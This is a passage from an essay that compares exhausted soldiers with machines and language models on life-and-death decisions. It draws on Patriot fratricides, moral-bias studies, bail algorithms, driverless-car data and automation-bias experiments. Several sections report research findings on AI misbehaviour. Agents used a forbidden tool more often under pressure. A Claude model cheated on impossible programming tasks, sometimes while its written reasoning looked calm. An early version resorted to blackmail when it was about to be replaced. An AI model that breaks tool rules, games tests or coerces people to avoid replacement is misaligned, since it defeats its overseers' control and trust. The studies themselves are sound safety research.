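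Across twelve models, the share of tasks in which the agent used the forbidden tool rose from 18.6% before any pressure to 46.9% by the end. Some of this rise might have happened without pressure, because every message gave the agent another chance to break the rule. If an agent had the same probability p of using the forbidden tool at each of the 13 stages, its probability of using the tool at least once would be 1 − (1 − p)¹³. The last column of the table shows the result of this formula for five of the models.

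| Model | Before any pressure | By the end | Expected from 13 equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | over 99% |

Only one of the twelve models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did worse than the formula predicts. The formula exaggerates the effect of repetition, however, because a model that refuses once in a situation will probably refuse again. More than 90% of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a message, which is some evidence that the messages mattered. But a reminder without a threat might have had the same effect, and the design does not separate the effect of the threat from that of the reminder.

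When Sehwag and colleagues asked the agents whether the forbidden tool was allowed, they answered in more than 99% of cases that it was not, so ignorance of the rule does not explain why they broke it. OpenAI's o4-mini also used the tool far more often when its name sounded harmless (59.3% of tasks) than when it sounded harmful (15.8%), although the tool's function and the warning in the instructions were the same. A targeting system with this weakness might spare a "hospital" and approve an attack on a "medical logistics site".

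All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and they differ widely. More capable models were not noticeably safer. No human took the test, so it cannot show whether a person with a failing tool and an impatient boss would have behaved better.

### Emotion without feeling

Pressure may affect language models because they learn from human writing, in which desperate people often cut corners. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard human anxiety questionnaire, which has 20 statements such as "I am tense" and is scored from 20 to 80. The model scored 30.8 with no text beforehand and an average of 67.8 after reading first-person accounts of traumatic events. A military story produced the highest score, 77.2. When a relaxation exercise followed the accounts, the average fell to 44.4.

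Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor and did not test whether the model's decisions changed. GPT-4 may simply have answered in the voice of the narrator it had just read. But newer models still react to emotion in a text. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, a test of advice about brain aneurysms, GPT-5.4 cited medical guidelines in 56% of its answers to patients who feared a rupture, compared with 38% for patients who feared the treatment. It also hedged less. This may not be a fault, since a good doctor might adjust her wording in the same way.

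There is better evidence from inside a model. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. During programming tasks with no honest solution, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and faded once the cheat had worked.

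To find out whether the desperation pattern caused the cheating, the researchers strengthened it artificially, and the model cheated more. Strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less. They got similar results in a test where the model played an office assistant about to be replaced by another system. An early version resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs, and that rate rose when the researchers strengthened the desperation pattern and fell when they strengthened the calm one. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything, but a state like this can distort the model's decisions even if the model doesn't feel it.

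Two findings bear on the case for unemotional robots. Weakening the model's "nervous" pattern made blackmail more common, so reducing something like fear worsened its conduct. Under strong "desperation", the model also sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A sergeant can often see that a soldier is close to breaking, but someone reading only the model's output would have had no warning.

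A ship's gun that follows a written rule has not learned how desperate people behave, and a message from an executive cannot hurry it. Nor has a network that only recognises objects in pictures learned such behaviour. The findings matter for weapons mainly if an army lets a language model propose or choose targets. A deadline can still harm the decisions of simpler machines, because it leaves them less time to collect data.

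### Running for too long

Machines do not get sleepy, but some perform worse the longer they run. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The cause was a rounding error in the system's clock that grew as the system ran, according to a 1992 US General Accounting Office report quoted in the AI Incident Database.

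The clock counted tenths of a second, but a computer that works in binary cannot store one tenth exactly. Each count was off by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error had grown to

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The system looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky, found nothing and did not fire. Its designers had expected it to move often and to run for only a few hours at a time. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock, so the fault resembled tiredness in that it came from running too long without a break.

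Long conversations cause a different problem for language models. A model normally works from the whole conversation each time it replies. As the conversation grows, an instruction from the beginning becomes one passage among thousands, and the model may give it too little weight. For example, a model told at the start of a mission to treat a school as occupied could later neglect that order. The model's earlier mistakes also stay in the text, and it may build on them. Newer models can handle much longer texts than those of a few years ago, but they may not use every part equally well. Length can also become a kind of pressure. Anthropic found that the "desperate" pattern rose late in a long programming session, when Claude registered that it was using up its allowance of text.

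Long tasks are risky even for a machine whose performance never declines. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing 100 steps without an error. The last step is no more likely to fail than the first, so this differs from tiredness, but a commander who relies on the result still gets a wrong answer more often than not.

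A machine can at least be restored faster than an exhausted soldier, who needs a night's sleep. A restart corrects a drifting clock in minutes, and a new conversation clears a model's old mistakes. But the new conversation also clears any information about the street that the model has collected since morning, unless somebody has saved it.

### Preconceptions from training

A machine that has just started can still favour some answers over others. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people on moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for inaction over action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people answering questions about helping others chose the altruistic option about half the time,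 whether or not it required them to act. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

Most of the models also leaned towards the word "no". A model might say no to leaving a meeting to help a roommate, and then say no to staying in it. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, reversing the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar lean towards "no" in separate tests. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

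Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these biases by comparing versions of one model, Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the biases were absent from the version trained only to predict text and from a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version had both biases, so the training meant to make the model behave well probably caused them.

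In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer models in 1.35 million trials. Each question asked either whether the model approved of a course of action or whether it opposed it, with "yes" and "no" printed in either order. Let d₁ be how much more often a model favours the course when that requires answering "yes" than when it requires answering "no", with "yes" printed first, and let d₂ be the same difference with "no" printed first. A consistent model would score zero on both. The effect of the word is (d₁ + d₂)/2, and the effect of its position is (d₁ − d₂)/2.

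For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, d₁ was −0.91. It favoured the same course 91 percentage points less often when it had to say "yes" to do so, though Huang could not decode some of its answers. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna, a later model, looked almost consistent, with a d₁ of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, Luna strongly preferred the affirmative verdict, however the question was phrased. An ordinary test for yes–no bias would have missed this preference, which measured 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

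These biases concern verdicts in words, and a weapon that never answers a question in English will not have them in this form. But any learned system can acquire preconceptions from its examples. In statistics, a prior is what one believes before seeing the evidence, and the two combine by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence.

If nine out of ten long, dark objects in a network's training pictures were rifles, the network will behave roughly as if it started from odds of 9 to 1 that the object at the window is a rifle. If the blurred image is five times as likely to come from a rifle as from a broom, the odds become 45 to 1, and the network reports a rifle with almost 98% confidence. But if only one such object in ten is a rifle in that district, the correct odds are 5 to 9, or a probability of about 36%. A robot allowed to fire at 90% confidence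 would shoot, although the object is probably a broom.

Machines can acquire preconceptions about values in the same way. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that language models overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of other cultures. An officer who asked such a model how villagers would react to a strike might get a confident answer based mostly on people from other cultures.

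### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Engineers can also build their expectations directly into a weapon. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In late March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and destroyed it. On 2 April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. SpaceNews reports that a battery also locked on to an American F-16 between the two shootings.

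The software could not feel fear or grief, but it still classified the Tornado as a missile because the aircraft's flight matched its criteria. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry concluded that those criteria were too general, because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq might have had. The battery also queried the aircraft electronically and received no friendly reply. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so it was cut off from other units that might have recognised the Tornado.

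In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide about the Tornado. The crews could have intervened, but the Patriot force had a culture of "trusting the system without question". In a later report for CNAS, an American think tank, Hawley (2017) describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. The Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification, unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who had misread accurate data.

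The Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which a largely automatic system makes sense. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in Iraq, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With about 60 Patriot units in the area, there were millions of opportunities for one of them to observe a friendly aircraft.

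The system made very few mistakes per sortie, shooting down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 flights. But by Hawley's count, American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets, so the two mistakes were 18% of their engagements. To see how this can happen, suppose a classifier recognises every missile but mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. With 1,000 missiles and 1,000 aircraft, it would raise 1,000 correct alarms and one false one. With nine missiles and 41,000 aircraft, it would raise nine correct alarms and 41 false ones, so 82% would be false. An operator would be right to trust the software's alarms in the first case but not in the second.

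### The same error in every copy

According to the AI Incident Database's summary of the US Central Command's report, the battery that shot down the F/A-18 notified a coordination centre. The centre also mistook the jet's flight path for a missile track, so it did not correct the battery's error.

Suppose that each of two machines wrongly identifies a target 2% of the time, and that both must agree before either fires. The probability that both are wrong about the same target is

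p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is 0.02 and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both are wrong only 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,500 cases. If they are identical copies with identical data, ρ is 1 and both are wrong 2% of the time, so the second machine adds nothing. Even at a correlation of one half, the figure is about 1%.

Tired people tend to make more varied mistakes. One soldier may forget that a family lives in the house while another remembers the family but misreads the map, and either may notice the other's error. But a platoon that has missed the same night's sleep, heard the same briefing and lost the same friend will share some of its errors. Several members of the Vincennes crew, for example, remembered the same descent, which never happened. Human variety therefore helps only when something preserves it, such as review by someone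 who was not on the patrol.

Shared errors are more dangerous in a large force. An exhausted soldier might mistake a farmer's irrigation pipe for a rocket launcher at one checkpoint. If a robot makes the same mistake because its training pictures included no such pipes, every robot with the same software may make it wherever farmers carry them. A hundred robots might make no more mistakes in a year than a hundred soldiers, but far more of the robots' mistakes could happen in the same week.

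Buying from several companies may help less than hoped. The Decoder describes a study in which commercial language models from different firms largely agreed even on ambiguous moral questions, which the researchers attributed to similar training on human preferences. Huang's newer models also mostly ranked the dilemmas in a similar order. This agreement is weak evidence that the shared answers are right.

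### Whether the faults can be corrected

Defenders of machines can reply that an error shared by every copy of a program is easier to correct than many different human errors. Engineers can reproduce the mistake by running the recorded data through the same software, then change the program, test the change on thousands of old cases and update every copy. Nobody can recreate the exact conditions in which the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and every new recruit has to learn the lessons of that incident from the beginning.

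Some recent work supports this reply. Anthropic's researchers could measure and reduce a harmful internal state, and they suggest monitoring it as an early warning. Huang found that the wording biases could be separated from a model's underlying judgement. When the models rated each course of action on a scale, their answers stayed fairly stable across different forms of the question and mostly matched the decisions they gave in free text. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had only small biases of every kind Huang measured. Finding out which of a tired officer's answers depended on the wording would mean putting the same twenty dilemmas to her thousands of times, which seems impractical.

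But the faults did not disappear as the models improved. Every configuration Huang tested had at least one measurable bias, and the newest were not the most consistent. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 suggests that corrections can also create faults. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion might teach it to hide the internal state rather than remove it, which would make the fault harder to find.

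An organisation also has to act on what it finds. Israeli users had reported the Patriot's clock problem two weeks before the attack at Dhahran, and corrected software reached the base the day after it. A series of tests before 2003 had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but according to Hawley, its developers did not fully fix the problem and the crews' training did not include warnings about it. The Army later revised the software, but in a test of the new version, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent. Hawley blames poor training as well as the machine, and says the request to release the software mostly ignored the human problems.

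The misclassification of a Tornado is plainly an error, but other biases are harder to judge. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that anyone who removes such biases must first decide which ones to keep, since some are useful. A preference for inaction is a fault in an adviser who tells people not to report a crime. In an armed robot that cannot tell a rifle from a broom, the same preference would usually agree with the legal presumption that a person is a civilian. An engineer correcting that preference would have to decide how much of it to keep. More testing could show how the robot would behave at each setting, but not which setting was right.

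## How machines compare with people on morally loaded decisions

Sleep-deprived cadets overlook civilians, and language models change their answers when a question is reworded. A commander choosing between a tired officer and a machine would need to see both make the same decisions. Researchers have come closest to such a comparison in battlefield medicine, moral advice, bail hearings and driving. They rarely recorded whether the people were tired, and in medicine and moral advice they had no independent way to tell who was right.

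### Triage by a matched algorithm

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, is studying whether people will delegate life-and-death decisions to AI. It is using triage, in which a medic with several casualties and too few supplies has to choose whom to treat first. According to *In the Moment*, DARPA's summary of the programme of that name, experts disagree about such decisions and have to make them despite ambiguity. The researchers therefore build an algorithm that decides as a particular person would, rather than look for the correct answer, and then test whether that person trusts it.

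Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain how the matching works. A participant goes through a series of triage problems under time pressure. Each problem tests one preference, such as whether she would rather save the most lives or go first to the worst injured. Her answers form a distribution, which shows what she usually prefers and how consistent she is. The researchers then measure how far the algorithm's answers differ from hers. If P is her distribution, Q is the algorithm's and M is the average of the two, the difference is

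½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The result is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all. Suppose a medic chooses to save the larger number in 80% of problems. An algorithm that also does so in 80% of them would score 0, and one that does so in only 20% would score about 0.28.

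In an early study of 32 medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, a closer match did not predict more trust. In the next study, Cohn and colleagues showed participants a score for the severity of each patient's injuries. A closer match on saving the most lives then predicted trust, but a closer match on patients' later quality of life did not. When the researchers rescored the same answers with a new method, both kinds of match predicted trust. This is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, because they developed the method after seeing the disappointing result.

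McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report better results from 64 American military medical staff. They measured preferences such as how far a medic favours her own unit and how far she considers whether patients were to blame for their situation. These preferences also predicted what participants did in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise. When participants had to choose between an AI matched to them and an unmatched one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. That equals the target for the programme's second phase, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by the contractor Kitware. But the correlation between matching and trust was only about 0.22, so matching accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

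Both options in that choice were AI systems, so the 85% is not a comparison between a machine and a medic, and it does not show that either system's patients would have been more likely to survive. McVay and colleagues do not report how tired the participants were. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes similar trials in October 2025, in which British researchers told participants only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had reviewed was an AI. The government announced those trials in March 2026 without giving results.

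An algorithm matched to a person also copies preferences that the person perhaps ought not to have. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents a set of triage problems in which the "correct" choice is the one that fits the target preference. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a thief and a person who tried to stop him, both injured, the thief more seriously. An unadjusted model treated the thief first, but a model set to favour patients with more "moral merit" treated the other person first. A military medic who applied that preference to a badly wounded enemy would break the First Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment.

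Matching could still help tired medics. A medic could do the triage problems when rested, and after two nights without sleep, the algorithm could show her what she would normally have chosen. McVay and colleagues list emergency back-up as a possible use, but their results do not show whether exhausted medics choose differently than they would when rested, or whether they would accept the correction.

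### Advice that readers prefer

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues published a comparison of moral advice from GPT-4o and Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas without knowing that some of it came from an AI. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. Appiah had time to think and revise his newspaper column, so his advice should be much harder to beat than an exhausted officer's judgement.

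The ratings measure what readers thought of the advice, and readers may be wrong. Suppose a shop refunds a customer too much by mistake, and she asks whether she may keep the money. Raters who would keep it themselves may score a warm, fluent reply that she can keep it above a correct reply that she should return it. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to trusting the casual verdicts of online raters over an answer Appiah had thought about at length.

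Style probably affects the ratings too. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its advantage. In an earlier study by Aharoni and colleagues, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, American adults preferred GPT-4's explanations of right and wrong to those of undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to that study, attributes the preference to style. Aharoni and colleagues doubted that the model had moral intelligence. Although it could distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, they noted that criminal psychopaths can too.

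Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed some of these problems. They gave GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate and used 20 dilemmas that had appeared after the model's release. Their raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 17 experts, mostly academics and clergy. The raters found GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made these choices, so their preference could have been due to chance. The experts' ratings are better evidence than those of casual readers, though advice can be rated useful without being right.

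A second experiment by Meincke and colleagues shows that people's opinions of advice can depend partly on something other than its quality. Of the people who had not yet seen any advice, 72.6% preferred to get it from a human expert. In a group that read both answers with the sources labelled, 53.2% preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% in a group that read the same answers without labels.

### Grading the reasoning

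Grading the reasons for a decision avoids relying on readers' overall impressions. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Some criteria reward a response for including something important, and others penalise it for including something harmful. Each has a weight from 1 to 3. The score is in effect

100 × (weight of the criteria satisfied) / (weight of all the criteria).

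Suppose one of the dilemmas were about the soldier looking up at the window. A response might earn 3 points for recognising that the figure could be a resident, 2 for suggesting that she take cover to gain time, and 3 for not advising her to fire at once. A response that did everything except suggest cover would earn 6 of the 8 points, a score of 75.

Two responses can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both score well. To check this, one group of experts wrote good answers to 30 dilemmas and another group wrote good answers that argued for the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and the difference could be due to chance.

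Fourteen models satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing different considerations against each other. Even the philosophers' own good answers did not score much above 50 overall. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and an answer of about 500 words, the length the philosophers wrote, can hardly satisfy them all. The test therefore shows where models are relatively weak, but not that they reason worse than people do.

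All the models dated from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Their scores barely correlated with their results in mathematics or programming, so the large advances in those subjects since then are not evidence of similar progress in moral reasoning. But with only 14 models, the comparison could have missed a moderate correlation.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared models with people directly. They gave 12 published dilemmas to six models and 22 members of the public, and kept the best human answer to each. Then 590 raters compared pairs of answers on five skills, such as identifying what mattered morally and recognising what further information was needed. No model did significantly worse than the people on any of them. GPT-4o's advantage at identifying what mattered was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale. This means that raters would be expected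 to prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time, because

e^0.33 / (1 + e^0.33) ≈ 0.58.

Published dilemmas usually contain little except the morally important facts. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that buried these facts among irrelevant details. This time, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying which facts mattered.

This result bears on the choice between a tired person and a machine because Olsen's sleep-deprived naval cadets had the same difficulty. The models in Kilov's second experiment may have been worse at this than a rested person but better than an exhausted one. Nobody can tell from the two experiments, because they used different tasks and scoring. Current models may also do better than those Kilov tested.

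### Bail decisions

American judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial can be partly checked against outcomes. The judge has to predict whether a defendant will come back to court, and court records show whether those who were released did. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, analysed more than 750,000 such decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained an algorithm on some of the cases and simulated its decisions in others. The simulation suggested that the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates.

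The simulation had to fill in outcomes that nobody had observed, because we cannot know whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues began by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That would be wrong if the judge had a good reason for jailing someone that the data did not include, such as the defendant's announcement in court that he would flee.

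To check the assumption, the researchers relied on defendants having come before lenient or strict judges more or less by chance. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew. The algorithm then chose which of these people to jail, until it was jailing as many defendants as a stricter judge did. It got better results than the stricter judges.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to imitate the judges, and it outperformed them. It had learned their usual policy without their inconsistencies. The researchers suggested that mood could cause some of these inconsistencies. Tiredness could too, although the records did not show how tired the judges were. But a rested judge might be just as inconsistent if he gives too much weight to a defendant's appearance.

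Later research on judges who override algorithms is mixed. In 2023 Angelova, Dobbie and Yang reported that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better and seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have, a skill that would be lost if algorithms replaced every judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues studied cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's risk score. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and following it automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. The algorithm was a simple points system, so a more sophisticated one might do better.

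Even with perfect predictions, someone has to decide the moral question of how likely a defendant must be to miss his trial before a court may jail him, although the law presumes he is innocent. The simulation in which Kleinberg's algorithm reduced missed court dates did not address this question, because it kept the share of defendants jailed the same as under the judges and changed only which defendants were jailed.

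### Driving

Driverless cars have been compared with people over far more decisions than any other machine discussed here. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the American company Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives the difference as 841 crashes and says it was greater for pedestrians and cyclists. If both figures describe the same comparison, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes, compared with about 185 for Waymo.

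Those figures come from Waymo, but an independent study also favours its cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, based on about 50 million miles of driverless travel. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin, so the average may hide local differences.

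The human baseline here averages over drivers who are alert, sleepy, drunk or looking at their phones. A machine does not get sleepy, so it should have an advantage over the sleepy drivers, and these results support the claim that machines can avoid some harm caused by fatigue. But fatigue cannot explain most of the 82% reduction. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which studied video of drivers' faces before crashes, estimated in 2018 that drowsiness was a factor in roughly a tenth of them. Replacing every drowsy driver with an alert one would prevent about 10% of crashes at most. The other causes may include sensors that cover every direction at once.

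The crash figures are weak evidence about moral judgement, because people seldom disagree about what a driver should have done to avoid a crash. To brake for a cyclist, a car has to detect her and predict where she is going, without deciding whether her life matters more than a passenger's. Dilemmas that require such a decision are too rare to affect crash rates much. A car can also usually slow down when its predictions are uncertain, whereas a soldier who waits may allow someone else to be killed.

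Crash figures also leave out some serious misunderstandings that don't cause a crash. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction zone closed to traffic. One tried to drive around highway patrol cars holding back other vehicles. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so the incident did not worsen its injury rate. A drowsy driver might also have missed the closure signs, but most drivers who saw the patrol cars would have understood they had to stop. A weapon that avoids most ordinary mistakes could similarly fail to understand a roadblock, a truce or a surrender.

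### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given the same moral decisions to a machine, rested people and exhausted people. Such a study should use soldiers or medics who make similar decisions in their work. Each participant would take the test twice, once after normal sleep and once after at least thirty hours awake, with different scenes of equal difficulty. The order of the sessions would be random, to keep the effects of practice, which complicated Killgore's results, separate from those of lost sleep. Some participants in each session should also face noise and tight deadlines, to distinguish the effects of stress from those of tiredness.

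The participants should see video and hear radio messages instead of reading a description. In some scenes, the only sign of a family might be washing on a line, among many irrelevant details. The machine should receive the same recordings and have the same time to respond. Researchers should also test it after a long period of operation, under pressure from its instructions, and in places unlike those in its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a warning from Haas and colleagues that language models may answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints. If the machine uses a language model, researchers should therefore test it with several wordings of each instruction.

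The researchers would have to decide what counts as a right answer before anyone took the test. In a staged scene, they would know whether the object was a rifle. Lawyers could agree in advance on clear cases, such as a surrender. Contested questions of proportionality should have no single correct answer. Instead, participants could say after sleeping whether they stood by their decisions, and experts could grade the reasons without knowing who or what gave them. The researchers would need to count wrongful attacks and wrongful failures to act separately, because otherwise a machine that never fired might appear to have perfect judgement.

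The number of decisions needed depends on how similar the error rates are. If two groups make errors at rates p and q, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

decisions from each group. In the earlier worked example, exhausted soldiers wrongly killed 5 people per 100 engagements, the machine 2 and rested soldiers 1.5. If we treat these as error rates, comparing the machine with exhausted soldiers would take nearly 600 decisions from each, or six from each of 100 volunteers. Comparing it with rested soldiers would take about 10,800, or 108 from each volunteer, and more if one person's errors tend to resemble each other. A modest study could therefore show that a machine does better than exhausted soldiers, but it would take a far larger one to tell an army whether sending rested soldiers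 would be better still.

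## What happens when a tired human supervises a machine

An army can use a machine to inform an exhausted soldier and still leave the decision to her, so it does not have to choose between the two. Ramos (2026) defends this arrangement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, beginning with a bad decision of his own.

In August 2009 Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, his men had taken several casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos told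 his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

He does not blame tiredness, although he had been fighting for most of a day. His account also fits scenario fulfilment. The radio intercepts gave everyone a reason to expect the enemy, so the snipers and gunners may have been confirming a shared expectation. Ramos thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. It could have helped only if one of the feeds contained conflicting evidence, such as a report placing friendly troops at that spot. But a computer can easily compare every request to fire with every known friendly position, and doing so takes no moral knowledge.

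Ramos would still not let the machine decide. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse a sensor. In close ground combat, he says, soldiers infer what people intend from context and behaviour. His examples include a figure in an upstairs window who may be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. He argues that "AI computes; it does not judge", which is close to Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing.

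His own mistake is an awkward argument for human judgement, since he made it despite having elite troops, good radios and air support. It better supports a partnership in which the machine detects what a tired man overlooks and the man understands what the machine cannot. That works only if each actually corrects the other. Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. People who plan human supervision can idealise the supervisor in the same way.

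### People who give up correct answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested it on decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of aerial pictures, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant could keep or change the decision.

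To encourage participants to take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike leaves. They also warned that the robot could be wrong. Its opinions were actually random. When it disagreed with participants, they changed their decision about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% in their first answers to about 50% in their final answers, which is no better than chance. Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent deferred to it more often.

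Deferring to the machine was sometimes reasonable, because the participants had seen each picture very briefly and someone who is unsure should usually take a second opinion seriously. But they gave too much weight to an adviser whose record they did not know. They were also ordinary volunteers, and a trained drone crew might change its mind less often.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice they believed came from a human analyst, and others received advice they believed came from an AI. The descriptions made the adviser sound more or less competent. Participants could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were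 the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most.

A short course on a new targeting system might therefore make soldiers trust it more than they should. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were pessimistic about training. They concluded that both experts and beginners show automation bias, and that instructions do not prevent it. They also concluded that people neglect to monitor a machine mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, which is always the case for a platoon leader under fire.

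### Lost sleep and short deadlines

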